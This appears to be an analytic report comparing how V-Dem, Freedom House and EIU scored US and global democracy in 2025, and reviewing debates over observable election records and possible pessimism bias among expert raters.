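Mainwaring and his co-authors found that Freedom House scored left-wing governments more harshly, and that some changes in its scores reflected changes in its criteria rather than in the countries. The second fault matters more for measuring decline. A constant bias would not affect the trend, just as constant strictness does not in V-Dem's ratings. But if the bias depends on a country's relations with the United States, a diplomatic quarrel could look like a decline in democracy.

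## Comparing the indices on the United States and the world in 2025

V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU all lowered the score of the United States for 2025, but by amounts that look hard to reconcile. Nord and colleagues report that the country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell by 24% and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the country's score by 3 points out of 100 and still rates it Free. EIU lowered the score by 0.2 points out of 10, and the country's rank fell from 28th to 34th.

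### The fall on a common scale

V-Dem's 24% is the fall as a share of the United States' 2024 score, which was 0.75 (down from 0.79 in 2023). The table instead gives each fall as a share of the whole scale. It also shows the largest one-year fall between 2005 and 2024, from the series that Pew Research Center compiled.

| Index | Before | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Largest earlier fall | Label |
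|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | 0.08 (2017) | From liberal to electoral democracy |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 3% | 3 (2017 and 2020) | Still Free |
| EIU | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | 0.07 (2011, 2016 and 2021) | Still a flawed democracy |
| Polity | +8 | 0 | 40% | – | From democracy to anocracy |

EIU's 2025 cut to the United States' score was the smallest as a share of the index's scale, but EIU's scores for the country rarely change much. The cut was almost three times EIU's previous largest, and V-Dem's was more than twice its own previous largest. Freedom House's cut was the least unusual compared with its past changes, because it had made cuts of the same size in 2017 and 2020.

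The indices also differ in how the US decline ranks against declines in other countries. V-Dem recorded no larger one-year drop anywhere. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the United States and Bulgaria had the sharpest falls among the 88 Free countries, but five countries rated Partly Free or Not Free lost 5 points or more. In EIU's index, six countries lost at least 0.33 points.

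V-Dem's standard deviation for the US score in 2025 is 0.054. If the 2024 score was about as uncertain and the errors were independent, the change between the two years has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The score fell by more than twice that, so random disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the fall. A shared change in the experts' mood would have to be tested for separately.

Polity's score adds little to the other three because it dates from January 2025, so it cannot confirm what the other producers concluded about the rest of the year. Pew Research Center reports that the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, wrote that month that the United States "lies at the cusp of autocracy".

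### The questions that moved

In V-Dem's data, legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one-third, though it is 29%. The component that fell furthest did not do the most damage to the index, however. The formulas for the EDI and LDI give a rough estimate of how much each component contributed:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Fall in the LDI if nothing else had changed |
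|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | about 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | about 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Clean elections, suffrage, elected officials | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

The two approximate values are inferred from the published index scores. On this estimate, pressure on the media and other critics lowered the LDI more than the weakness of Congress did. Nearly half of the fall in the LDI therefore reflects something other than power moving to the president.

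Twenty-one indicators fell substantially between 2023 and 2025. Oversight of the executive by other state bodies had one of the steepest falls, from 3.2 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues point to the president's dismissal of inspectors general (internal watchdogs) at 17 or more agencies. They also contrast his 225 executive orders with the 49 laws Congress passed, almost all on minor matters.

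At Freedom House, three questions lost a point each:

- whether elected leaders determine policy (from 3 to 2)
- safeguards against corruption (from 3 to 2)
- freedom to express personal views without surveillance or retribution (from 4 to 3)

Freedom House attributes the first of these cuts to gridlock in Congress, including a 43-day government shutdown, and to the president claiming emergency powers and taking over spending decisions that belong to Congress. The score of 2 does not distinguish between a legislature that cannot act and an executive that acts without it.

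Freedom House left its scores for the media, academic freedom and the courts at 3, although its own account of the year describes problems in all three areas. It reports that assaults on journalists rose from fewer than 90 to 188, and cites a media investigation which found that the administration had defied or resisted the courts in over a third of the cases it lost. V-Dem's experts lowered their ratings on all three subjects. Freedom House and V-Dem largely agree about what happened but differ on whether it was enough to move a country down a category.

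The fall of 0.2 in the United States' EIU score matches the loss of one point out of 14 on the functioning of government and half a point out of 17 on civil liberties. EIU attributes the larger loss to less transparency and a less effective civil service. Congress's failure to check the president is central to V-Dem's account but seems to have had little or no effect on the EIU score. EIU credits the courts with limiting the damage, which fits the small fall in V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints.

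### Whether AI is among the reasons

None of the three accounts of the United States cites AI, or the government's use of it, as a reason for a lower score. Nord and colleagues do not mention AI in their chapter on the country. EIU, in a passage on polarisation, mentions only the social media algorithms that harden people's opinions.

Freedom House comes closer to addressing AI in its discussion of corruption. An investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates agreed to make a $2 billion transaction in a digital currency issued by a company that the president's family co-founded. Weeks later, the administration scrapped a rule limiting sales of advanced chips and agreed to give the Emirates access to them. Freedom House treats this as a possible conflict of interest but does not discuss what the chips are for. It also mentions racial bias in the risk-assessment tools that courts use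 when deciding whom to detain before trial, but its score for due process did not change.

All three accounts do cover the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative that the businessman Elon Musk led in early 2025 to cut spending and modernise government software. It is the nearest thing in the 2025 reports to the shift of power that this kind of search is looking for, because someone without elected office gained control over agencies while the constitution stayed the same. Each producer filed it under a different heading:

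- Nord and colleagues discuss its mass layoffs as part of the removal of constraints inside the executive.
- EIU counts its cuts against the functioning of government, and objects that an unelected and unconfirmed employee directed much of the work.
- Freedom House describes its attempts to take over agencies' databases and spending systems under transparency, where the score stayed at 3.

The US score on Freedom House's question about domination by forces outside politics also stayed at 3. Freedom House notes that Musk owns companies with major government contracts, spent more than $280 million on the 2024 campaigns of Trump and his allies, and threatened to fund challengers to members of Congress who opposed his priorities. A company that gained influence by running a ministry's AI would probably attract less attention than Musk did.

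The fall in the US scores is therefore evidence that the indices can respond when power shifts without a change in the law, at least when it shifts through hundreds of public orders and lawsuits. It is not evidence that AI concentrated power.

### What the midterms can change

V-Dem's US election scores for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote. Its experts will assess the midterms of 3 November 2026 for the next release, due in March 2027.

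Raters had many developments in US elections to consider before anyone voted. Nord and colleagues report that the Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter lists or election records and sued the 24 that refused. According to Freedom House, Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their districts to gain about seven Republican seats, and California responded with a map meant to add five Democratic ones. Courts had blocked much of a presidential order requiring voters to prove their citizenship.

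Even a harsh rating of the election by V-Dem's experts would barely lower the LDI for 2026. The published scores imply a value of about 0.90 for clean elections. If the experts lowered it to 0.70 and nothing else changed, the LDI would eventually fall by about 0.07. But V-Dem averages scores by day, and only 59 days of 2026 fall on or after election day, so the LDI for 2026 would fall by only about 0.01. The rest of the drop would appear in the figure for 2027, which V-Dem would publish in March 2028.

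Improvements would also show up late in the indices. Before the midterms, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) argued that a Democratic majority in either chamber would be an enormous hurdle for the president's agenda. But the new Congress takes its seats in January, so any revival of congressional oversight could raise legislative constraints only from 2027. Freedom House, however, does not average over days, so its next edition could register the whole effect of the midterms in its questions on legislative elections and election rules.

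### Criticism and defence of the US scores

In an appendix to *Democracy Report 2026*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators (Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell) stand by the data but object to the report's methods of aggregation, its neglect of uncertainty and its "inflated language". Their objections are mainly to its account of the world as a whole, but they agree that US democracy declined more in 2025 than in any other year in the country's history. They list media freedom first among the causes.

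Nord and colleagues defend the US score by citing others who reached similar conclusions, including the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky and a group of more than 300 former national security and intelligence professionals. They also cite the Trump Action Tracker, which lists 2,651 actions and statements that echo those of authoritarian regimes. These sources offer some support, but they are based on the same events that V-Dem's experts were reacting to, and a count of bad acts can't show a decline without a comparison with earlier presidents.

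Verfassungsblog supports the downgrade with a similar list of events, and also warns that the country is slipping towards V-Dem's "grey zone" between democracy and autocracy. The numbers don't support this warning, since the US score on the EDI is 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.052, and the boundary is at about 0.5.

### The world in 2025

The indices' headline findings about the world conflict more directly. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. Freedom House reports a twentieth consecutive year of decline, with 54 countries deteriorating and 35 improving. EIU's world average rose from 5.17 to 5.19, and EIU suggests that the "democracy recession" may be ending.

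Most of this conflict disappears when the comparison covers the same year and gives every country the same weight. Between 2024 and 2025, V-Dem's average LDI fell from 0.374 to 0.372, or 0.2% of its scale, while EIU's average rose by 0.2% of its scale. V-Dem's principal investigators report that the LDI did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries. The United States accounts for about half of the fall in the average LDI.

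EIU and Freedom House agree on how common decline was. EIU says that almost 75% of countries improved or stayed the same, so slightly more than a quarter declined. Freedom House found declines in 54 of the 195 countries it covers, or 28%. But Freedom House's headline compares how many countries fell and rose, while EIU's is based on the average score, which a few large gains can change a lot. Gabon, which was returning to civilian rule after a coup, gained 1.31 points, and Bolivia gained 1.12 after a free election. Together they added 0.015 to EIU's world average, most of its net rise. Freedom House counts them as two of the 35 countries that improved.

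V-Dem's 44 countries are those in an ongoing episode of autocratization, and only ten of them were new to the list in 2025. The principal investigators consider the start and end points of these episodes arbitrary in many respects and prefer to compare all countries over a fixed period. That comparison still shows a decline, with the LDI significantly lower than in 2015 in 48 countries and higher in 15. EIU's average had also fallen for eight years before pausing in 2025. All three producers therefore show a decline over the past decade.

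Weighting by population makes the results look worse, largely because of the United States. In Western Europe and North America, the share of people living in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in one year, mainly because V-Dem reclassified the United States, which has 343 million people. EIU, by contrast, describes a recovery in the "world minus one", meaning the world without the United States. But EIU's average counts every country equally, so leaving out the United States would add only about 0.001 to the rise.

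Differences in what the indices measure matter more for particular regions than for the world average. In Western Europe, EIU's average score rose, which EIU attributes to slightly greater public confidence in political parties. V-Dem's LDI does not include that factor. V-Dem added Italy and the United Kingdom to its list of autocratizing countries, and their LDI scores fell by 0.05 and 0.06 in a year. EIU lowered the score of at most one of them, because it lowered only two of the region's 21 countries and one was Sweden. In South and Southeast Asia, EIU's scores for political participation rose as protests spread, while its scores for the functioning of government fell. Someone looking for a concentration of power there would learn more from the score for the functioning of government than from the total.

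## Checking a decline against observable facts

V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU report a decline in democracy. Observable indicators, such as whether incumbents lose elections, can help check whether that decline comes only from raters becoming more pessimistic.

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), applied this check to the world as a whole. Leaders who ban rival parties, take over television stations or put loyalists in charge of counting votes mostly do so to stay in office. If more leaders were succeeding at this, incumbents should be winning more elections, and by larger margins. Little and Meng found that they were not. They accept that some countries have declined, including Hungary and Venezuela, but doubt that the world as a whole has.

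### The election results and other records

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy (NELDA) covers every national election from 1945 to 2020, and the Database of Political Institutions (DPI) covers parties, legislatures and executives. Little and Meng took their data on attacks on the press from the records of the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a non-profit.

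| Observable fact | Trend in the world |
|---|---|
| Incumbent party lost the last election | Rose from 1980 to 2000, no clear pattern since |
| Winner's share of votes (presidents) or seats (legislatures) | Fell between 1980 and 2020 |
| Years the ruling party has held office, capped at 20 | Roughly constant |
| Multiparty competition, from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
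| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s; about 55% around 2010, after a slight rise |
| Constitution limits the leader's terms | More common after the Cold War, flat since |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Countries vote in different years, so the first row uses each country's most recent election if it was held within the past six years. This makes the series steadier but slow to show changes, since the figure for 2020 still includes elections held several years earlier.

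Term limits allow a more direct test because a leader who wants to stay past one must do something others can see. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34. The count of attempts includes leaders who persuaded a court to reinterpret the constitution instead of changing it. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, and they show no clear trend over time. The worst year was 2006, well before most scholars were writing about backsliding.

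Only the records on journalists show a clear worsening, and only in part, because more journalists were imprisoned but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng suggest that governments that firmly control the courts can jail their critics, while weaker ones resort to killing. If so, the change could mean that governments have become better at control.

### The same records since 2020

Incumbents have continued to lose elections since 2020. Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency of Brazil in 2022, Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, and the governing parties of Britain, the United States and Botswana lost in 2024. The Botswana Democratic Party had governed since independence in 1966, and Little and Meng had listed it among the world's extremely long-lived ruling parties. But a list of famous defeats leaves out the incumbents who won, so it cannot extend the series. Extending it would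 require counting every election since 2020 under the same rules. The rules matter because a party can win the most seats and still lose office, as Law and Justice did in 2023.

CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counted 330 journalists in prison on 1 December 2025, down from a record 384 a year earlier but above 300 for the fifth year running. This census includes people arrested long ago, so it changes more slowly than a count of new arrests would.

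The fall in murders of journalists has reversed. According to CPJ's *Record 129 press members killed in 2025* (2026), more journalists and media workers were killed in 2025 than in any year since its records began in 1992. At least 104 of the 129 died amid armed conflict. Little and Meng used only the cases that CPJ classes as murder, because deaths in combat are mostly not attempts to silence the press. CPJ counted 47 murders in 2025, the most in a decade, and holds Israel responsible for 81% of them, which leaves about nine in the rest of the world. The total is grave, but it mostly reflects one war, so it is weak evidence on whether leaders in general are entrenching themselves at home.

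CPJ published those figures before it reviewed its own records. Arab News' *Media watchdog CPJ reviews Gaza journalist death toll amid Hamas obituaries row* (2026) reported that the review followed the discovery that some people on the list had been identified as Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad combatants. In September, CPJ (2026) announced that it had removed 22 names. A Turkish news report, Bianet's *CPJ* (2026), adds that the review covered 229 deaths, restored six people to the list and reclassified 12 cases. Nobody disputed the deaths, but CPJ had to judge who counted as a journalist and why they had died.

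### Twelve facts in one index

To summarise the trends, Little and Meng built an index by rescaling 12 variables to run from 0 to 1 and taking their plain average for each country and year. Eight of the variables, and so two thirds of the weight, concern electoral competition. Three concern constitutional rules (term limits, succession and how to dismiss a leader), and one is the share of adults who can vote. The index leaves out the attacks on journalists.

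The world average of this index rose sharply at the end of the Cold War, continued to rise, but more slowly, after 2000, and was close to its highest level in 2020. Over the same two decades, the EDI and Freedom House's score declined modestly. The index was roughly flat in both democracies and autocracies, so gains in autocracies were not hiding losses in democracies.

Weighting countries by population changes the result. The weighted index drops from about 2018, though it was volatile before that, and most of the drop disappears when India and China are excluded. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, which lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.75. Because China has about 18% of the world's people, that change alone would lower the weighted average by roughly 0.045.

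China's score of 1.00 is also the strongest evidence against the index. Knutsen and colleagues point out that China held this score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when China's EDI was 0.10. The index had only four variables for China, all easy to satisfy on paper. Turkey received its best score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

Low thresholds cause much of this. The DPI measure of legislative competition has seven categories, and the top one includes any country whose largest party wins less than 75% of the seats. A government can do a great deal of harm to an opposition before the country drops out of that category. Knutsen and colleagues found that the index correlates with the EDI at 0.56 among country-years with an EDI below 0.4, but at only 0.16 among the rest. Both indices can distinguish dictatorships from democracies, but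 they are only weakly related among countries that hold reasonably free elections, where a reader would look for early signs of a shift in power.

In 2025, for example, the LDI of the United States fell steeply, but hardly any of the 12 facts would have shown a problem. The incumbent party had just lost the presidency, rival parties could compete, adult citizens' legal right to vote was largely unchanged, and the constitution still limited presidents to two terms.

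In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng say they never meant the index for comparing countries. They built it to show whether a set of facts had changed on average, and had warned readers not to treat it as a democracy score. This is a fair defence against the Chinese and Turkish examples, since a measure that scores a country too high every year can still show a trend.

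Missing data make this check less reliable. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of country-years lack at least a quarter of the variables, and that data tend to be missing where the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) was falling. An average that leaves out declining countries will understate decline. Little and Meng reply that many gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections, and they take this as a reason to study democracies and autocracies separately.

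### How objective the facts are

Knutsen and colleagues also dispute the idea that these facts are free of judgment. Two people coded about a fifth of the cases in NELDA, and they agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on the hardest question. Little and Meng find this argument puzzling, because V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, and its model assumes error only in the expert-coded ones. Little and Meng seem to be right that the two kinds of variable differ, though only in degree, as Knutsen and colleagues argue.

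Freedom House objects that the chosen facts are too few. It notes that the Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 murders of journalists in Russia before 2010 and only six afterwards, so a reader who went by murders would conclude that press freedom there had improved. In fact, the government had closed newspapers and driven the independent press abroad, which left fewer journalists to kill. Freedom House's own scores for elections hardly changed after 2005, while those for expression, association and the rule of law fell. Its data on elections therefore agree with Little and Meng's, but it disagrees with them about how much the other freedoms should count.

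The political scientists Levitsky and Way largely agree with Little and Meng in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*. Anyone can recheck an election result, but not an expert's reasons for choosing a particular score. They also argue that turnover matters because a leader who loses office has less time to build a network of clients or gain firm control over the courts, the election authorities and the army.

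Their sharpest criticism, however, is of headlines more than data. V-Dem had announced that democracy was back to its 1986 level, based on an average that weights countries by population. But V-Dem counted 44 democracies in 1986, 96 in 2017 and 90 in 2022. Levitsky's agreement with V-Dem about the United States in 2025 does not contradict this criticism, because one country barely changes a world average.

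The philosopher Crasnow (2025) argues in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* that neither camp has examined what "objective" means. The word can describe people who are free of bias, methods that produce reliable results, or an account that is accurate. Little and Meng worry about biased people, and V-Dem responds with better methods, but neither settles whether a measure of democracy is accurate, because scholars disagree about what democracy is.

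Crasnow proposes judging a measure by how well it fits with theory, observation and the research that relies on it. She compares this to the history of the thermometer. Scientists started from the feeling of heat, built instruments that roughly matched it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling. By this standard, China's score of 1.00 fails at once, even though coders could reproduce it perfectly. But a measure that was the first to detect a new kind of power shift would also fit badly with existing theory, and researchers might discard it for that reason. Crasnow does not say which side is right about backsliding.

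### Subtler means

If the observable facts are stable while expert scores fall, experts may have become harsher, though Knutsen and colleagues tested for this and did not find it. Or leaders may have switched to methods that experts notice but simple records don't show, such as ordering tax audits of newspapers or appointing allies to an election commission.

Knutsen and colleagues argue that such a switch would make the records less informative every year. Their example is a test for election fraud that checks the digits in reported results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once researchers had published the test, a careful official could pass it by randomising the digits. Similarly, a leader who knows that observers look for stuffed ballot boxes has good reason not to stuff them.

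Little and Meng accept that the methods of undermining democracy have changed. They cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that elected executives caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% of more recent ones, with military coups accounting for most of the rest. But they deny that a change of method means more backsliding. They argue that if leaders had become better at subtle cheating, they should be winning more often. Little and Meng therefore call it an "extraordinary claim" that major backsliding is taking place only in ways that can't be checked against observable facts, and put the burden of proof on those who make it.

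Little and Meng acknowledge a gap in this reply. Incumbents might have become less popular at the same time as they tilted elections in their favor, so that the two changes cancelled out. For example, a government that would have lost a fair contest by ten points might lose by three, and the record would show only a defeat. Little and Meng knew of no evidence that incumbents had been governing worse. High inflation in many countries since then makes the possibility easier to believe, and makes recent defeats harder to treat as proof of fair competition.

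A more basic assumption in the argument is that leaders gather power to keep their jobs, so their success shows up as election wins. This assumption can fail with AI. If a tax authority depends on one company's models and the government loses an election, the company has the same hold over the new minister as it had over the old one. The same is true where officials sign what an AI system decides. In both cases, incumbents can lose as often as ever because the power has moved to someone who did not run for office.

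Electoral turnover is more informative when a president uses obedient AI systems to replace officials who might refuse an order. A president who steps down after losing has not used those systems to stay in power. But the successor inherits the systems, and the officials who might have refused an order are gone. Levitsky and Way's point that defeat breaks up a leader's network applies to people who owe their posts to that leader, not to software that takes instructions from whoever holds the office.

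Even if AI helped incumbents win, the effect would be slow to show up in election results. Incumbents have recently lost about a third of elections. At those odds, an incumbent party in a single country would win seven elections in a row about 6% of the time by luck alone, and eight in a row about 4% of the time. With a vote every four years, eight wins span 28 years. The effect would not show up any sooner in the worldwide average. If AI made incumbents unbeatable in 10 of 170 countries, the share losing would fall from 33.3% to 31.4%, but chance typically moves that share by 3.6 points if elections are independent of one another.

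None of this is evidence that AI has shifted power, because records that would miss such a shift would look the same if none had happened. Little and Meng's demand for proof applies to claims about AI as much as to claims about populist presidents. Someone who suspects a hidden shift should be able to name a record that it would change, even one unrelated to elections.

### Where the two sides agree

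In their reply, Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputes the central finding that electoral competition did not decline in the decade to 2020. They accept that the average falls further with a broader definition of democracy, expert ratings, or population weights. Everyone in the exchange agrees that some countries are backsliding and that democracy spread widely after the Cold War. Little and Meng also concede that observable measures may lean towards formal institutions, which are easier to see, and that records on civil liberties might have shown more decline.

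The remaining gap between the averages is small, so a dispute about the global trend can depend on how a few countries are scored. Little and Meng roughly calculate that if experts scored ten countries too low by a fifth of the scale, the average for 200 countries would fall by 0.01.

Little and Meng offer two possible explanations for the stability of election results. Leaders may not be attacking democracy more often than before, or they may be trying to but failing because voters punish them. In the second case, the experts could be right about the attempts while election results accurately reflect the outcome. Telling the two explanations apart would require records of the attempts themselves, and Little and Meng ask researchers to collect more data on attacks on judges, government ownership of the media and curbs on civil liberties.

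## Testing whether experts have become more pessimistic

Little and Meng suspect that part of the measured decline in democracy comes from experts giving lower scores than they once would have for the same conduct. Experts may read so much about backsliding that they come to expect it in the country they rate. Or their standards may have risen, so that a minister's threat to a newspaper counts as harassment today but would not have in 2005. If most experts shared either change, V-Dem's measurement model would treat it as a real decline.

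Even a small bias could create a false global trend. The average LDI across countries fell by about 0.04 between 2012 and 2025, or 0.003 a year, while the LDI of the United States fell by 0.18 in 2025 alone. A bias big enough to explain the whole global decline could therefore be far too small to explain the American one. A test could rule out a large bias and still miss one this small.

### Patterns in V-Dem's ratings

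V-Dem's experts can see and change their earlier ratings each time they return. An expert who has become stricter might lower a 3 for 2012 to a 2. Knutsen and colleagues looked for such revisions by comparing individual ratings in the 2019 and 2023 releases. For the expert-coded indicators in the EDI, fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed a score, and the changes were not consistently downward. With the indicators behind the LDI's liberal component included, net revisions to the years since 2000 were downward for 11 indicators and upward for 15.

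But experts also rarely revise their earlier scores because doing so takes time and means admitting a mistake. An expert who became stricter in 2018 and applied the new standard only to new scores would never revise anything, yet would produce the false decline that Little and Meng suspect.

New experts are a second possible source of drift, because people's standards seem to depend on which years they rate. Experts on the period before 1920 tend to be somewhat less strict than those on recent decades. Coppedge and colleagues describe a correction for this, which V-Dem also applies to experts who have rated only the years after 2005. If these newcomers average 2.6 for a country in years when the long-serving experts average 3.0, V-Dem adds 0.4 to the newcomers' ratings when it calculates the model's starting values. It does not adjust the ratings of experts who joined for the 2020 release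 or later, because they also rate earlier years, which already seems to bring them closer to their colleagues. If the long-serving experts have become stricter too, the correction aligns the newcomers with that stricter standard. Coppedge and colleagues refer readers to a working paper by Tetteh and Edgell (2024) for a detailed analysis of whether experts' errors plausibly change over time.

If experts worldwide had become more pessimistic, scores should also have fallen in many countries at once. But Knutsen and colleagues found that the EDI did not change significantly in more than 100 countries between 2012 and 2022. Where it did fall, experts most often lowered their ratings for censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society, and least often those for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities. This is good evidence against a bias that affects every country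 and question equally, but weaker evidence against one that mainly affects countries in the news.

Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether countries' yearly changes in the EDI had become more alike, and found that they had, if anything, become less alike. This check could easily miss a small bias. If experts lowered every country's yearly change by the same amount, the average change would fall but the spread would stay the same. The average change is tiny, but 0.003 is also tiny.

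Their last check suggests that bias would be most likely to appear in answers to vague questions. They compared how much experts disagreed on a specific question (whether any opposition party boycotted an election) and a vague one (whether the election was free and fair overall). Disagreement about boycotts followed no clear pattern, but disagreement about fairness was greater in some cases, including recent years and less democratic countries. A vague question leaves more room for an expert's mood to affect the answer, although a mood that all the experts shared would not make them disagree.

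### Bright Line Watch

Political scientists formed Bright Line Watch in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy. The group regularly surveys political science faculty at US universities, of whom 500 to 1,000 typically respond, and also polls a representative sample of the public. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used 19 waves of these surveys to look for signs of the suspected bias. Most of these researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that they might share the bias if it exists.

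The most engaged experts did not rate American democracy the lowest, although that would be expected if alarm distorted ratings. Experts who had answered many of the surveys gave about the same ratings as those who had answered one or two. In October 2022, experts who did not use Twitter gave the United States an average of 65 out of 100, those who used it without regularly posting about American democracy gave 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave 66. The weekly posters were the most pessimistic only in their predictions for the next five and ten years.

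V-Dem does not seem to recruit pessimists either. In mid-2023, 544 respondents answered questions about V-Dem, 44 of whom had worked as its experts. Respondents whom V-Dem had invited gave higher average ratings than the rest for 12 of 13 countries, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Few of them were rating the country they covered for V-Dem, so the comparison reflects their general outlook more than their work for V-Dem.

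Experts also rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did, and the gap was widest in 2023. They distinguished more sharply between the 30 statements about American democracy. For example, 90% of experts thought the country fully or mostly met the standard of government statistics free of political influence, but only 9% thought so of unbiased electoral districts. The public's figures ranged from 15% to 56%, so its answers seem to reflect a general mood more than a judgment of each statement.

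All of these tests compare groups at a given time. If all political scientists had become more pessimistic, frequent respondents would still match infrequent ones. The surveys also began in 2017, after the suspected bias would have set in, and the public is a doubtful benchmark because its own mood changes.

Experts' ratings of the United States tended to stay between 65 and 70 through years of alarming news about democracy. In a later wave, they fell to about the middle of the scale, according to Strength In Numbers' *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*. Steady bad news does not easily explain this sudden drop.

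Partisanship might bias the trend in experts' ratings. Across the 30 statements, the experts' assessments correlated with those of Democratic voters at about 0.8 throughout, and much less with those of Republicans. A constant partisan slant would not affect the trend, but experts who lean Democratic could become harsher whenever a Republican takes office. The two largest falls in V-Dem's score for the United States since 2005 came in 2017 and 2025, the first years of Donald Trump's two terms. That timing fits both a partisan reaction and a real decline, so telling them apart requires looking at what the government did in those years.

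### An experiment on V-Dem's own experts

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether the experts who produce V-Dem's ratings have become more pessimistic. The team includes two of V-Dem's principal investigators, but Little and Meng commented on the design. Of 1,681 experts who had worked on V-Dem's 2024 update, 334 answered a short survey about how democracy had changed over the past decade, in the world and in their own country.

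Among these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. The correlation does not show which view came first, since an expert on a country in decline may assume that the rest of the world is going the same way.

To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues randomized the order of the questions. Just under half of the experts answered the question about the world first, so that they had the global trend in mind when they judged their own country. The survey also asked about restaurant quality in that country, which the state of democracy worldwide should not affect. On the scale in the table, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

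| Trend in the expert's country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy beforehand made experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants, but not about democracy in their own country. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can prevent a general mood from affecting their judgments on the subject they know best.

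The results support that conclusion only weakly. The two effects do not differ significantly, so the question order could have lowered both answers by 0.06. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. If the true effect on views of democracy were 0.05, a survey of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

A single question is also a weak substitute for years of news, as Meng pointed out to the researchers. Both groups of experts had seen the same coverage before the survey began. If it had already made all of them stricter, the order of the questions would make little difference, and the experiment would not detect the change.

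Marquardt and colleagues then calculated how much each expert's ratings of their main country had changed between 2012 and 2023, and compared experts on the same country who held different views. The next table shows how much this change differed, as a share of each indicator's scale, between an expert who saw a substantial improvement and one who saw a substantial decline.

| Indicators | View of own country | View of the world's past decade | Expectation for the world's next decade |
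|---|---|---|---|
| All expert-coded indicators | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Those in the LDI | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Eight especially vague or general ones | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ratings followed experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world, as expected if experts mostly use local knowledge. Views of the world mattered most for the eight vague questions, where the hypothesis predicts the largest bias. Marquardt and colleagues judge that global pessimism played a minor role at most.

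Even a minor effect of pessimism could be enough to explain a decline in the global average, though. The experts' average view of the world's past decade was 0.18, which is 0.32 below "no change". If pessimism caused the whole association for the LDI's indicators, it would have lowered the ratings by 0.09 × 0.32, or about 0.03. These experts' ratings on those indicators fell by an average of 0.03, so pessimism could account for the entire average decline in this sample.

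This is an upper estimate, because some of the association probably comes from experts' views of their own country influencing their views of the world. Even so, the estimated effect is far too small to explain a steep national fall. On a 0-to-4 indicator, 0.03 of the scale is 0.12 points, while the US indicator for whether the legislature investigates the executive fell by 1.4 points in two years. A mood specific to American experts could have a stronger effect, but the experiment did not test for one.

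### Recent events, hindsight and nationality

V-Dem records when each expert enters a rating. In *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, Weidmann (2024) used these timestamps to test whether dramatic events in a country shortly before an expert rated it affected the expert's ratings of earlier periods. They did, but the effect was small and mostly limited to questions directly related to the event. This evidence is useful because it comes from reactions to real events, whereas Marquardt and colleagues relied on a survey question. But the study tested the effect of short-lived shocks, so it is weaker evidence about a slow rise in standards.

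Memory can also distort ratings and hide a decline. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* argues that experts may exaggerate afterwards how foreseeable an event was. An expert who rates 2015 after a democratic crisis in 2020 may see warning signs that few people noticed at the time, and give 2015 a lower score. The decline from 2015 to 2020 would then look smaller than it was.

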